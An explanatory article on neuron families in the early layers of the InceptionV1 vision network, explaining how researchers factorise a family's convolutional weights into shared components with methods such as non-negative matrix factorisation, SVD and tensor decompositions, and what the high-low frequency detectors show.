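# Neuron families in vision networks and the shared weight components that build them

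## Background: convolutional weights and families of early neurons

In the early layers of networks that recognise images, many artificial neurons belong to families, groups that detect different versions of the same visual feature, such as one kind of curve at many angles. What a neuron detects depends on its incoming weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In some families, the weights are built from a few shared components, arranged differently in space for each neuron. Most of the evidence comes from one network, InceptionV1. In 2020 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI and several collaborators analysed its early layers neuron by neuron in a series of articles called Circuits, and later work has studied the same layers with newer methods.

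### How a convolutional neuron computes its response

An image enters the network as a grid with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns that grid into another, usually with many more numbers at each position. Each number at a position belongs to a different channel, and "neuron" (or "unit") in this literature means one whole output channel. A neuron applies the same weights at every position, so a detector for vertical edges works in the corner of a photograph as well as in the middle.

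At a given position the neuron takes a small window of the previous layer, multiplies each number in the window by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. If the total is negative, zero takes its place. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For neuron $o$ at position $(x, y)$ the response is

$$r_o(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\; b_o + \sum_{i,j,c} W[i,j,c,o]\; a_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

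where $a_c$ is the activity of input channel $c$, the indices $i$ and $j$ run over the window, and $b_o$ is the bias. Activity under a positive weight excites the neuron, and activity under a negative weight inhibits it. Take a window two pixels wide on a grey image, with a weight of +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and no bias. A bright left pixel (0.9) beside a dark right pixel (0.2) gives 0.7. Swap the pixels and the total is −0.7, which the ReLU turns into 0. The neuron detects an edge that is bright on the left and gives no response to its mirror image.

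Many neurons usually output zero. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) measured one curve-detecting neuron across a large set of photographs. Its total before the ReLU averaged about −200, and it was active in only 11% of cases.

A layer's weights form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal position in the window, vertical position, input channel and output channel. The weights for a single output channel belong to one neuron. In the first layer of InceptionV1, the window is 7×7 and the three input channels are red, green and blue, so each neuron has 147 weights, which form a small colour picture. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) reproduces such pictures for the 96 first-layer neurons of AlexNet, an influential 2012 network. Oriented edges and blobs of opposed colours are easy to see in them.

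Two layers later, a neuron has a 3×3 window over 64 input channels that no longer represent colours, so its weights cannot be drawn as a single colour image. The nine weights for each input channel can still be drawn as a grid, but that gives 64 grids for a single neuron, and each means little until one knows what its input neuron detects. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) lists this lack of context among the main reasons researchers have seldom looked at weights beyond the first layer. Another is the number of weights, since every neuron connects to many others and most of the connections are weak.

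### The early layers of InceptionV1

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network as GoogLeNet. The network set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It is small and old by current standards, but people still study it because few networks have had their early layers described so thoroughly. It has 22 layers with weights. The Circuits researchers treated the first five as its early vision and catalogued their 1,056 neurons in 2020. The neuron counts and window sizes below come from Szegedy and colleagues, and the typical features come from the catalogue.

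| Layer | Neurons | Window | Typical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7×7 | Gabor filters (striped patches that respond to edges at one angle); colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 1×1 | complex Gabors, which respond to an edge whichever side is dark |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3×3 | lines (about a quarter of the layer); fine and coarse textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | 1×1 to 5×5 | curves; small circles |
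| mixed3b | 480 | 1×1 to 5×5 | boundaries between objects; spirals |

The conv2d0 filters are messier than their counterparts in other networks. The catalogue suggests that the training signal reached the early layers only weakly, since InceptionV1 predates some of the techniques that now make deep networks easier to train, but this was a guess that could not be checked.

The first three layers are ordinary convolutions. A mixed layer has parallel convolutional branches with different window sizes, plus a branch that takes the maximum over a small neighbourhood before a 1×1 convolution. The network concatenates the branches' outputs. In mixed3a the branches contribute 64, 128, 32 and 32 neurons. To save computation, the 3×3 and 5×5 branches begin with a bottleneck, a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels. In mixed3a the bottlenecks reduce the 192 channels of conv2d2 to 96 and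 16 respectively.

This makes the weights harder to read, because in those branches no single trained number links a conv2d2 neuron to a mixed3a neuron at a given position. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) therefore multiplies the two convolutions together and treats the product as one set of weights, ignoring the ReLU between them. The Circuits researchers call these expanded weights.

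### Finding out what a neuron detects

Several families in these layers respond to texture. A useful measure of texture is spatial frequency, which is how often a pattern alternates between light and dark over a given distance. Fur and small print contain many high frequencies, while an out-of-focus background has mostly low ones.

Feature visualisation produces an image that a neuron responds to strongly. Starting from random noise, a program computes how to change each pixel to increase the neuron's response, adjusts all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. The method works equally well for a weighted combination of neurons, and researchers use it this way to picture the components that a family shares.

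Without further constraints, the result is an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron but resemble no photograph. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) compare three remedies: penalising or blurring away fine detail, shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps, and using a second, trained model to keep the image close to natural ones. Blurring also suppresses legitimate detail such as edges, which matters when the neuron responds to fine texture.

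A single visualisation may also show only part of what a neuron responds to. In one of their examples, a neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 appeared from its image to detect the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. The three authors then optimised several images at once, with an objective term that pushed them to differ. Some of the new images had no eyes. The neuron turned out to respond mainly to fur texture, and one of the photographs that activated it was of a spoon.

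Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised the more serious objection in *Don't trust your eyes*. They deliberately built networks whose visualisations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the network behaves on natural images. They also found that ordinary, unmanipulated networks process visualisations very differently from natural input. A visualisation is therefore best taken as a hypothesis about a neuron, to be checked by other means. The Circuits researchers made such checks, at least for the neurons they studied closely. Olah and colleagues give seven kinds of evidence that curve detectors detect curves, including feature visualisation, the photographs that activate the neuron most, and tuning curves.

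A tuning curve, a standard tool in neuroscience, plots a neuron's response as one property of the stimulus varies. Cammarata and colleagues made tuning curves for the curve detectors of mixed3b by rotating photographs that activated them. They also drew artificial curves so that they could vary angle and radius separately. Some of these simple drawings raised a neuron's response up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference. The drawings also revealed a weakness, because barely visible changes in angle or radius could shift the response by several standard deviations.

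### Neuron families and the 2020 catalogue

A neuron family is a set of neurons in one layer that detect the same feature up to a change such as rotation or hue. The curve detectors in mixed3b are an example. Each neuron responds most strongly around its own preferred angle, and as the image turns, one neuron's response falls while another's rises. Their tuning curves together cover the circle, apart from a few gaps. This family is equivariant, meaning that transforming the image moves the response from one member to another. A single neuron is invariant to a transformation if its response hardly changes under it. For example, a complex Gabor responds about the same when the dark and light sides of an edge are swapped.

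"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1", the 2020 catalogue, describes its neuron families as ad hoc. Olah and colleagues suspected that some of the families exist in the network, but regarded many others as categories of convenience or as guesses in which they had little confidence. They also studied the neurons unevenly, writing whole articles about a few and spending only a few minutes on many others. In mixed3b they found a good number of neurons that fitted no simple description, partly because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. They describe one in a later layer that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and so belongs to no obvious family.

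Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained an automated method on mixed3b's responses to rotated and mirrored copies of images. The features it extracted fell into clusters that largely correspond to the catalogue's families. This is decent support for those families, though the method had rotation and reflection built in, and the match rests on inspecting a two-dimensional map of the clusters. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the curve detectors all read from one continuous structure in the layer's activity, along which the angle of the curve varies smoothly. If that is right, the curve family is real, but the number of neurons it is divided into is somewhat arbitrary.

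### Rank, and the question about a family's weights

Members of a family respond to the same thing in different versions, so one would expect their weights to have a good deal in common. Matrix rank gives a way of saying how much. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of row-times-column products that add up to it. Suppose a neuron has a window with two positions, left and right, and three input neurons. Its weights make a table with two rows and three columns:

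$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 & 6 \\ -1 & -2 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table has rank 1 because a single product reproduces all of it. The row (1, 2, 3) is a fixed mixture of the three input neurons, and the column determines where that mixture excites the neuron (on the left) and where it inhibits it (on the right). If the last entry changes from −3 to 3, one product is no longer enough and the rank becomes 2. Trained weights are never this regular. Small irregularities raise their exact rank, so the practical question is how closely a sum of a few products can approximate them.

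The same idea extends to a family if the tables of all its members are stacked into one matrix, whose columns still stand for input neurons and whose rows cover every position of every member. If this matrix is close to rank 2, two mixtures of input neurons are enough to approximate the whole family's weights, and the members differ only in where those mixtures are placed. For example, fifteen neurons with 3×3 windows over the 192 channels of conv2d2 have 25,920 expanded weights. Two shared mixtures would reduce this to 654 numbers, 384 for the mixtures and 270 for their placements in the fifteen windows.

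In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a. These neurons respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Voss and colleagues thought that one short list of components could sometimes account for the weights of a whole family of neurons, and gave these detectors as a prominent example, together with the neurons that separate black and white from colour.

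## How a family's weights are split into shared components

Testing whether a few mixtures of input neurons account for a family requires extracting those mixtures from the trained weights. The Circuits researchers extracted them with a matrix factorisation in which a mixture can excite or inhibit a neuron but cannot contain a negative amount of any input. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes the method in a few lines and footnotes, without equations. The mathematics is standard, but the number of components one finds depends partly on the rules about signs.

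### From trained weights to a single matrix

A researcher first chooses which neurons belong to the family, usually from feature visualisations and tuning curves, because the factorisation does not identify families. Schubert and colleagues show the result for six of their fifteen high-low frequency detectors. Different weights could produce similar responses, so a short list of shared components is a finding about the chosen neurons, though not about the rest of the layer.

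Next comes the choice of an input layer. If the family sits directly on top of it, the trained weights can go into the factorisation as they are. In InceptionV1 a bottleneck often stands in between, and the calculation then uses expanded weights. Let $U[c,b]$ be the weight from input channel $c$ to bottleneck channel $b$, and $V[i,j,b,o]$ the weight from $b$ to neuron $o$ at window position $(i,j)$. The expanded weight from $c$ to $o$ is

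$$W[i,j,c,o] = \sum_b U[c,b]\; V[i,j,b,o]$$

Each term in the expanded weight is the product of the weights along one route through the bottleneck. Suppose an input channel feeds two bottleneck channels with weights 0.5 and −0.2, and the neuron gives those channels weights of 2 and 3 at some position. The expanded weight at that position is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. If both convolutions have windows larger than 1×1, the routes also differ in position and the combined window is larger than either one. For example, two 3×3 layers in a row give a 5×5 window.

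Voss and colleagues use software to do this multiplication. In a linear function, the gradient with respect to an input equals that input's weight. They therefore remove each non-linear step or replace it with the closest linear one, pick a neuron at one position, and compute the gradient of its value with respect to every number in the earlier layer. That gradient is the array of expanded weights. The programmer does not need to know how the model stores its weights. Researchers also don't have to interpret the bottleneck's channels, which are often polysemantic because the network compresses a lot of information into few channels.

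The main weakness of expanded weights is that they ignore the ReLU. If a bottleneck channel's total is negative for a given image, the ReLU blocks every route through that channel, but the expanded weight still counts those routes in full. Schubert and colleagues concede that the linear version is not a great approximation of the model's behaviour. They use it to examine how an input would influence the neuron if the neurons in between were active. Routes with opposite effects can also cancel in the sum, which is a problem for some neurons in the next layer. Over several layers, expanded weights take on smooth shapes that Voss and colleagues compare to electron orbitals, though they say it is not clear how to interpret them.

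The weights now go into the stacked matrix described earlier, here called $M$, with neurons and positions as rows and input channels as columns:

$$M[(o,i,j),\,c] = W[i,j,c,o]$$

Six neurons with 3×3 windows over the 192 channels of conv2d2 give 54 rows and 192 columns, or 10,368 weights.

The bottleneck limits the rank of this matrix even before training. Mixed3a's 3×3 branch passes through 96 channels and its 5×5 branch through 16, so the rank of the expanded weights cannot exceed those numbers. Schubert and colleagues warn that the bottleneck may be part of the reason they recover two factors so cleanly, since a 1×1 convolution followed by a 3×3 one has almost the same form as their factorisation. This concern is fair but limited, because 96 is more than the 54 rows that six neurons have. The architecture makes a small number of mixtures easy to learn, but it doesn't force that number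 down to two.

### One-sided non-negative matrix factorisation

The factorisation approximates $M$ by a product of two much smaller matrices:

$$M \approx S A^{\mathsf T}, \qquad A[c,r] \ge 0$$

Each column of $A$ is a channel factor, which lists how much each input neuron contributes to one mixture. The matching column of $S$ is the spatial factor, which gives that mixture's weight at every position of every neuron. Spatial factors can be positive or negative, which is why the method is called one-sided NMF (non-negative matrix factorisation). Two components describe the six neurons with 108 spatial numbers and 384 channel numbers, a total of 492 instead of 10,368.

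The entries of $A$ are restricted to non-negative values so that each mixture of input neurons behaves like a detector. The neurons' outputs are never negative after a ReLU, so the mixture's activity rises when any member becomes more active, and it is zero only when all of them are inactive. If negative amounts were allowed, a total of zero could mean either that nothing is present or that two strong inputs cancel. The spatial factors, however, need both signs, because a detector for fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right has to be inhibited when the two swap places.

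The usual objective is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between the real and the approximate weights:

$$\min_{S,\;A \ge 0}\; \lVert M - S A^{\mathsf T} \rVert_F^2$$

There is no general formula for the best $S$ and $A$ together, but either one is easy to find while the other stays fixed. A simple algorithm updates one component at a time. Write $\mathbf{s}_r$ and $\mathbf{a}_r$ for the columns of component $r$, and $E_r$ for what remains of $M$ after subtracting all the other components. Then repeat:

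$$\mathbf{s}_r \leftarrow \frac{E_r\, \mathbf{a}_r}{\mathbf{a}_r^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{a}_r}, \qquad \mathbf{a}_r \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{E_r^{\mathsf T}\, \mathbf{s}_r}{\mathbf{s}_r^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{s}_r}\right)$$

The update for $\mathbf{s}_r$ is an ordinary regression. The update for $\mathbf{a}_r$ is the same regression with negative results set to zero, which gives the exact answer because each channel's amount can be fitted separately. No step can increase the error, so the procedure converges, though possibly not to the best solution. Running it from several random starting points and keeping the result with the smallest error reduces this risk.

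The factors still need interpreting. For a channel factor, the researcher lists the input neurons with the largest amounts in the mixture, produces a feature visualisation of the whole mixture, and can measure its tuning curve as for a single neuron. For a spatial factor, the researcher splits the column of $S$ into one small grid per neuron, which shows where the mixture excites or inhibits that neuron. The scale of each factor is arbitrary, because doubling a channel factor and halving its spatial factor leaves their product unchanged. Schubert and colleagues scale their spatial weights to lie between −1 and 1, so their diagrams show each factor's pattern rather than its absolute strength.

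Voss and colleagues mention two drawbacks of working with factors. First, the network applies its ReLU to neurons rather than to mixtures of them, so the factors do not line up with the non-linear steps, which makes the analysis messier. Second, if each group of neurons has its own factors, someone must translate the factors back into neurons before the separate analyses can be combined into an account of the whole model.

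### What the sign rules do to the answer

A small example shows how much depends on the treatment of signs. Take one neuron with two positions, left and right, and three input neurons, of which two respond to fine texture and one to coarse. Let the neuron's weights be

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & -3 \\ -2 & -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

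Fine texture on the left excites the neuron and fine texture on the right inhibits it, while coarse texture does the opposite. The matrix has the form $M = \mathbf{s}\mathbf{v}^{\mathsf T}$, where $\mathbf{v} = (2, 1, -3)$ has entries of both signs.

The standard tool for finding low-rank structure is the singular value decomposition, or SVD. It writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each a column times a row, ordered from largest to smallest. The columns are orthogonal to one another, and so are the rows. Keeping the $k$ largest terms gives the closest possible rank-$k$ approximation. Here a single term reproduces $M$ exactly. Its channel part is $\mathbf{v}$ up to scale, a signed mixture that amounts to "fine minus coarse".

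One-sided NMF cannot use $\mathbf{v}$ as a channel factor because the −3 is negative. With one component, its best fit keeps the coarse input and drops the two fine ones, which accounts for 18 of the 28 units of squared weight, or 64%. With two components, the channel factors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3) with opposite spatial factors give an exact fit. The channel factors (3, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 4) also give an exact fit, since their difference is the same (2, 1, −3). Adding any non-negative vector to both channel factors keeps the fit exact, because the opposite spatial factors cancel it out. One-sided NMF gives no reason to prefer one of these pairs over another.

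A third approach uses ordinary NMF, which requires both matrices to be non-negative. It needs non-negative data, so one first separates the excitatory weights from the inhibitory ones and stacks the sizes of the inhibitory weights underneath as extra rows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \max(M,0) \\ \max(-M,0) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows hold, in order, excitation on the left, excitation on the right, inhibition on the left and inhibition on the right. Two non-negative vectors must produce all four rows by addition alone. Any pair that produces them exactly must consist of blends of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Addition cannot separate a blend into its parts, so the pair must be those two vectors themselves. Subtracting the inhibitory half of each spatial factor from the excitatory half then restores the signs. The result is a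 valid one-sided factorisation, the only one of its kind apart from order and scale.

| Method | Components for an exact fit | Channel factors in the example | Unique, apart from order, sign and scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 1 | (2, 1, −3) | Yes |
| One-sided NMF | 2 | (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3), or (3, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 4), and so on | No |
| Ordinary NMF on separated signs | 2 | (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3) | Yes |

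A unique factorisation does not necessarily show how training built the neuron. If training had built it from the mixtures (3, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 4), the neuron would have the same weights and respond the same way to every image, but NMF on the separated signs would still return the pair without overlap, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3). So if a factorisation assigns an input neuron to only one mixture, that may reflect the method's bias towards non-overlapping mixtures as much as anything in the network.

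The ambiguity shrinks when the two spatial factors are not exact opposites. $M$ then has rank 2, so SVD also needs two components. One-sided NMF can still blend the two mixtures with each other, but it can no longer add an arbitrary vector to both. Separating the signs still gives a unique answer if no input neuron belongs to both mixtures and each mixture has at least one position where it acts with a sign that the other does not have there. In the high-low frequency detectors, the two spatial factors are very nearly opposite, so the family is close to the small example. The finding of two components therefore depends partly on not allowing negative amounts, and a signed method might describe most of the same weights with one component.

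Schubert and colleagues do not spell out their calculation, but their description fits the approach with separated signs. They require non-negative channel factors, allow spatial factors of either sign, and remark that they "treat positive and negative influences separately". The available software is also consistent with that approach. Lucent, a PyTorch counterpart of the visualisation library Lucid, includes a helper that reshapes an array of any number of dimensions and passes it to the decomposition routines of scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library. Scikit-learn's NMF routine rejects negative numbers, so anyone who uses it on weights has to deal with the signs first.

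### Choosing the number of components

The natural measure of error is the share of the squared weight that the approximation misses:

$$\varepsilon_R = \frac{\lVert M - S A^{\mathsf T} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}$$

where $R$ is the number of components. SVD gives the lowest value that any method can reach with $R$ components, and it does so directly from the singular values $\sigma_r$, as the sum of $\sigma_r^2$ beyond the first $R$ divided by the sum of them all. One-sided NMF can at best equal this, and separating the signs can at best equal one-sided NMF, because each method adds a restriction to the one before. Comparing the three errors at the same $R$ shows how much of the fit the sign rules sacrifice.

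Principal component analysis (PCA), a close relative of SVD, is less suitable here. It centres the data by subtracting each column's average, according to scikit-learn's *Decomposing signals in components (matrix factorization problems)*. For weights, this shifts the zero point that separates excitation from inhibition.

The error never rises as $R$ grows, so it can't determine the choice of $R$ alone. A common approach is to plot the error against $R$ and look for the point where adding components stops reducing it much. A stricter test is to compute the channel factors from five of the family's six neurons, keep them fixed, and fit only a spatial factor for the sixth. If the family shares its mixtures, the sixth neuron should fit about as well as the others. Another useful check is to factorise six neurons chosen at random from the same layer. If two components fit them nearly as well,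 the result reflects the layer more than the family.

Small errors in the weights can still matter, because some input neurons are active far more often and more strongly than others. Multiplying each column of $M$ by its channel's typical activity before factorising partly accounts for this. The most direct check is to put the approximate weights back into the network and compare the neurons' responses to photographs with their original responses.

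The founding articles report few of these numbers. Voss and colleagues write that a very small number of components can often explain much of the variance, but give no percentages. Schubert and colleagues first saw two clusters of input neurons when they looked at the weights one by one, then extracted two factors to confirm them. They do not report the error of the fit, the size of a third factor, or the effect of putting the approximate weights back into the network. Their evidence for exactly two components is that the two factors look clear and that tuning curves confirm what each one detects. This is good evidence that the factors are meaningful, but it does not show how much of the family's weights they leave out, which a few lines of code could measure.

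### Reducing the channels to three colours

The same factorisation gives a quick way to look at weights in any layer. If the input channels are reduced to three factors, shown as red, green and blue, each neuron becomes a small colour picture, much like the weights of a first-layer neuron. Voss and colleagues recommend this as an easy first step. Their example of ten neurons from the 5×5 branch of mixed4d, a later layer of InceptionV1, shows clear spatial structure. The colours do not show what the inputs detect, so the picture is mainly a check that the neurons have learned something orderly.

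In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) used these pictures to compare whole layers. They factorised each neuron's weights separately, so which factor gets which colour is arbitrary, and they used a rule of thumb to keep the colours consistent across neurons. The three mixtures can still differ between neurons, so the same colour in two pictures may not represent the same inputs, but the layouts can be safely compared.

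In the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, the spatial layout of the weights is nearly the same everywhere, a pattern of horizontal stripes. Ludwig Schubert found the pattern by accident and thought it was a bug. No individual weight looks unusual, which helps explain why the pattern had gone unnoticed. The stripes mean that a neuron treats left and right much the same but distinguishes top from bottom. This is almost the reverse of high-low frequency detectors, which share their input mixtures and differ in spatial layout.

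To find the cause of the stripes, Petrov and colleagues trained a simplified network on ImageNet and changed one thing at a time. Like most vision networks of that period, it ended with global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before classification and so discards all information about position. When they rotated the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical, so the pattern comes from the photographs, not a numerical fault. Removing the pooling eliminated the stripes, but it also gave the final layer 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted. When they averaged only along the horizontal axis, the stripes disappeared from the last layer and appeared in the one before it.

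They then retrained the three standard networks with the same two changes. Rotation turned the stripes in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated them in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but not in VGG19. Their explanation is that the network learns to record vertical position in its channels before pooling destroys it. The rotation experiments make it very likely that the stripes encode vertical position. The role of pooling is less certain because VGG19 kept its stripes without it, and none of the experiments directly measured whether the later layers use the information.

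### Singular vectors of whole filters

Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, arrange the weights into a matrix differently, with one row for each output neuron's entire filter, including all positions and input channels. They apply SVD to each layer's matrix and propose interpreting the resulting singular vectors instead of neurons. Each vector is a pattern that fills the whole window, and its singular value is the factor by which the layer amplifies that pattern.

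Suppose two neurons use the same mixture of inputs, but one weights it positively on the left and negatively on the right, while the other weights it positively at the top and negatively at the bottom. If each row of the matrix is one neuron at one position, as in the Circuits work, every row is a multiple of that mixture and the rank is 1. The rank is 2 when each row is a whole filter, because neither row is a multiple of the other. SVD of whole filters can show that a layer repeats the same complete patterns, but it does not reveal a mixture that several neurons share in different orientations.

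Praggastis and colleagues compared their matrix with a much larger one that represents the whole convolution, which applies the same filter all over the image. In the second to thirteenth convolutional layers of VGG-16, their matrix has between 64 and 512 singular values per layer, while the larger one has more than a million. To judge between the two, they used earlier work by Martin and Mahoney, who had linked the distribution of a layer's singular values to how well a model performs on new data. Across three groups of image classifiers, the smaller matrix predicted test accuracy considerably better. This supports their choice of matrix, but it does not show that individual singular vectors correspond to features that a person would recognise.

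Praggastis and colleagues used small demonstrations, including a network with four trained layers that classifies handwritten digits. They measured how strongly each image activates each singular vector, averaged over all positions. A vector counted as significant for a digit if its average passed a threshold in at least 75% of that digit's images. Grouping the vectors by the digits they were significant for showed which classes share features in each layer. They argue that patterns with small singular values tend not to survive the ReLU, so the patterns with large values must carry what the network uses. Yet the ReLU acts on individual neurons, and they cite earlier work that found neurons easier to interpret than randomly chosen mixtures of neurons. Singular vectors are not random, but SVD forces them to be at right angles to one another, and real features may overlap. Signs are also a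 problem here. Praggastis and colleagues looked at both positive and negative responses to each vector and found the positive ones the most informative, so in practice they used one side of each signed component.

The enormous matrix is still useful for other purposes, such as limiting how much a layer can amplify a disturbance in its input. Engineers need all its singular values for that, because the smaller matrix provides only a loose bound. *LFA applied to CNNs* (van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl, 2025) describes a faster way to compute them, by splitting the convolution into separate spatial frequencies and solving a small problem for each. But the similarities among a family's filters are in the weights in the window, whatever the size of the image.

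### Tensor decompositions and compression

Flattening the weights into a matrix merges dimensions that one might prefer to keep apart. Tensor decompositions work on the array directly. For a family one can use an array $T$ with three dimensions: window position $p$, input channel $c$ and neuron $o$. The canonical polyadic decomposition, or CP, extends the idea of matrix rank in the simplest way, with one vector for each dimension:

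$$T[p,c,o] \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} x_r[p]\; y_r[c]\; z_r[o]$$

Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, stress that the main attraction of CP decomposition is its uniqueness. Under mild conditions, an array with three or more dimensions has only one CP decomposition, apart from the order and scale of the components. A matrix factorisation is not unique without added restrictions, such as orthogonal components or non-negative entries. CP therefore seems to remove the ambiguity over signs without those restrictions.

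CP's uniqueness guarantee fails for a rotated family, whose members share a mixture but place it differently. Each CP component has one spatial pattern, which every neuron uses at a different strength. The two neurons that place the same mixture left–right and top–bottom would therefore need two components with identical channel vectors. The simplest uniqueness condition that Borsoi and colleagues give does not allow this repetition. The channel vector would still be clear, but there would be many equally good ways to divide the spatial patterns between the two components. CP is also hard to compute in general, and a best approximation may not exist.

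The Tucker decomposition is more flexible. It compresses each dimension with its own matrix and joins the results through a small core array. One can also compress a single dimension and leave the others alone. Applied only to the input channels, this gives

$$T[p,c,o] \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} G[p,r,o]\; A[c,r]$$

which is the factorisation $M \approx S A^{\mathsf T}$ again, with the core array $G$ holding the spatial factors. One-sided NMF is therefore a partial Tucker decomposition with a non-negative $A$. It also inherits Tucker's weakness, which is that the factors are not unique without further restrictions.

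Schönfeld, Devos and colleagues (2026) use this separation between channels and space in *Transfer learning RGB models to hyperspectral images with trainable tensor decompositions*. Hyperspectral cameras record many wavelengths at each pixel, up to 224 in the datasets tested, while standard vision networks expect three colours. The team split each first-layer filter of a trained network into spatial and colour parts by CP or partial Tucker, replaced the colour part with a longer one that covers all the wavelengths, and trained only that part, leaving the spatial patterns unchanged. They report better accuracy and less overfitting than other ways of adapting the same kind of network. If that holds up, the spatial part of a filter is useful even without its original colours. They decomposed each filter separately, however, so the result does not show whether filters share components.

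Most work on low-rank weights has aimed to make networks smaller and faster. Schönfeld and colleagues trace it back to 2014, when researchers compressed trained convolutional networks with little loss of accuracy and ran the compressed layers directly, without rebuilding the original filters. Later versions used CP and Tucker decompositions. Many trained filters are close to low rank, so we should expect a family's weights to compress somewhat. That doesn't explain why the high-low frequency detectors in the Circuits work appear to be built from so few components, or why each component corresponds to something a person can recognise.

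## High-low frequency detectors: two components in rotated arrangements

The Circuits researchers did not expect to find high-low frequency detectors. They could more easily have guessed that curve detectors would exist, since biologists had already found similar neurons in animals. High-low frequency detectors are fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Schubert and colleagues treated them partly as a test of whether researchers studying a network neuron by neuron can make sense of features they didn't already have in mind. If they can't, the method would be of limited use. Their January 2021 article makes one claim about what the neurons detect and another about how the weights produce that behaviour. The second claim depends on the first, because the researchers chose which neurons to factorise by what the neurons seemed to detect.

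### What the fifteen neurons detect

The feature visualisations of these neurons all show a busy, fine pattern on one side and a smooth, coarse one on the other, with the dividing line at a different angle for each neuron. Schubert and colleagues regard these images as causal evidence, because optimisation changes the starting noise only in ways that raise the neuron's response. To look for other triggers, they optimised a batch of images for one detector, number 136 in the layer, with a diversity term that pushed the images to differ. All of the images still showed the contrast in frequency. Other patterns formed along the dividing line, but the researchers think these probably lie outside the part of the image that has a real influence on the neuron.

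The photographs that activate the detectors usually show a sharply focused object in front of a blurred background, such as a microphone's metal grille or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others have nothing to do with focus, such as the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. The detectors often respond at the edge of an object, but also where only the texture changes. Schubert and colleagues therefore distinguish them from boundary detectors, although the next layer uses them mainly to find boundaries.

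For a more controlled test, the researchers generated images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarse pattern in the other. They rotated these images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies to check that a neuron's preferred angle did not depend on one pair of patterns. Each detector responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen cover the full circle. Rotating one of these images by 180 degrees swaps its fine and coarse sides, so a different detector responds, whereas a line looks the same after that rotation.

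Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, recommend also checking a family by rotating photographs that activate one of its members. The Circuits researchers did this for the curve detectors. Schubert and colleagues report rotation tests only with synthetic images, so there is less evidence from photographs for the high-low frequency detectors.

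Entezari and Bair (2019) had already described neurons like these in a different network, AlexNet, in the preprint *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*. They started from the finding that some neurons in macaque V4, a middle stage of the visual system, respond more to blurred shapes than to sharp ones. They showed AlexNet 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur, then searched about 36 million patches of photographs for those that most excited or suppressed each neuron in the second convolutional layer. Some neurons preferred a boundary between a sharp region and a blurred one. Judging by eye, they put 36 of the layer's 256 neurons mainly in this group and another 16 partly in it. Schubert and colleagues do not cite the preprint, so the two groups probably found the feature independently.

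The preprint also shows the patches that suppress a neuron most, which the 2021 article does not. One AlexNet neuron responds most to patches with a blurred or blank lower left and texture at the upper right, and the patches that suppress it most have the reverse arrangement, as expected if the neuron compares the two sides. The patches it responds to most also tend to run from light to dark, so brightness may also affect its response. The shape test on its own identified only a few of these neurons, because blurring a whole shape raises the response on one side and lowers it on the other.

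In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) ran a test that bears on whether InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors respond to object boundaries in general. They collected the ImageNet images that most activate these detectors and those that most activate 57 boundary and curve detectors in a later layer. They then trained linear classifiers to distinguish the two sets using the internal activations of another network, ResNet-18. Accuracy was roughly 75 to 90%, depending on the layer, which is clearly better than guessing. However, the validation set had only 20 images, so this range amounts to 15 to 18 correct answers. The classifiers could also have used any other difference between the two sets, such as colour.

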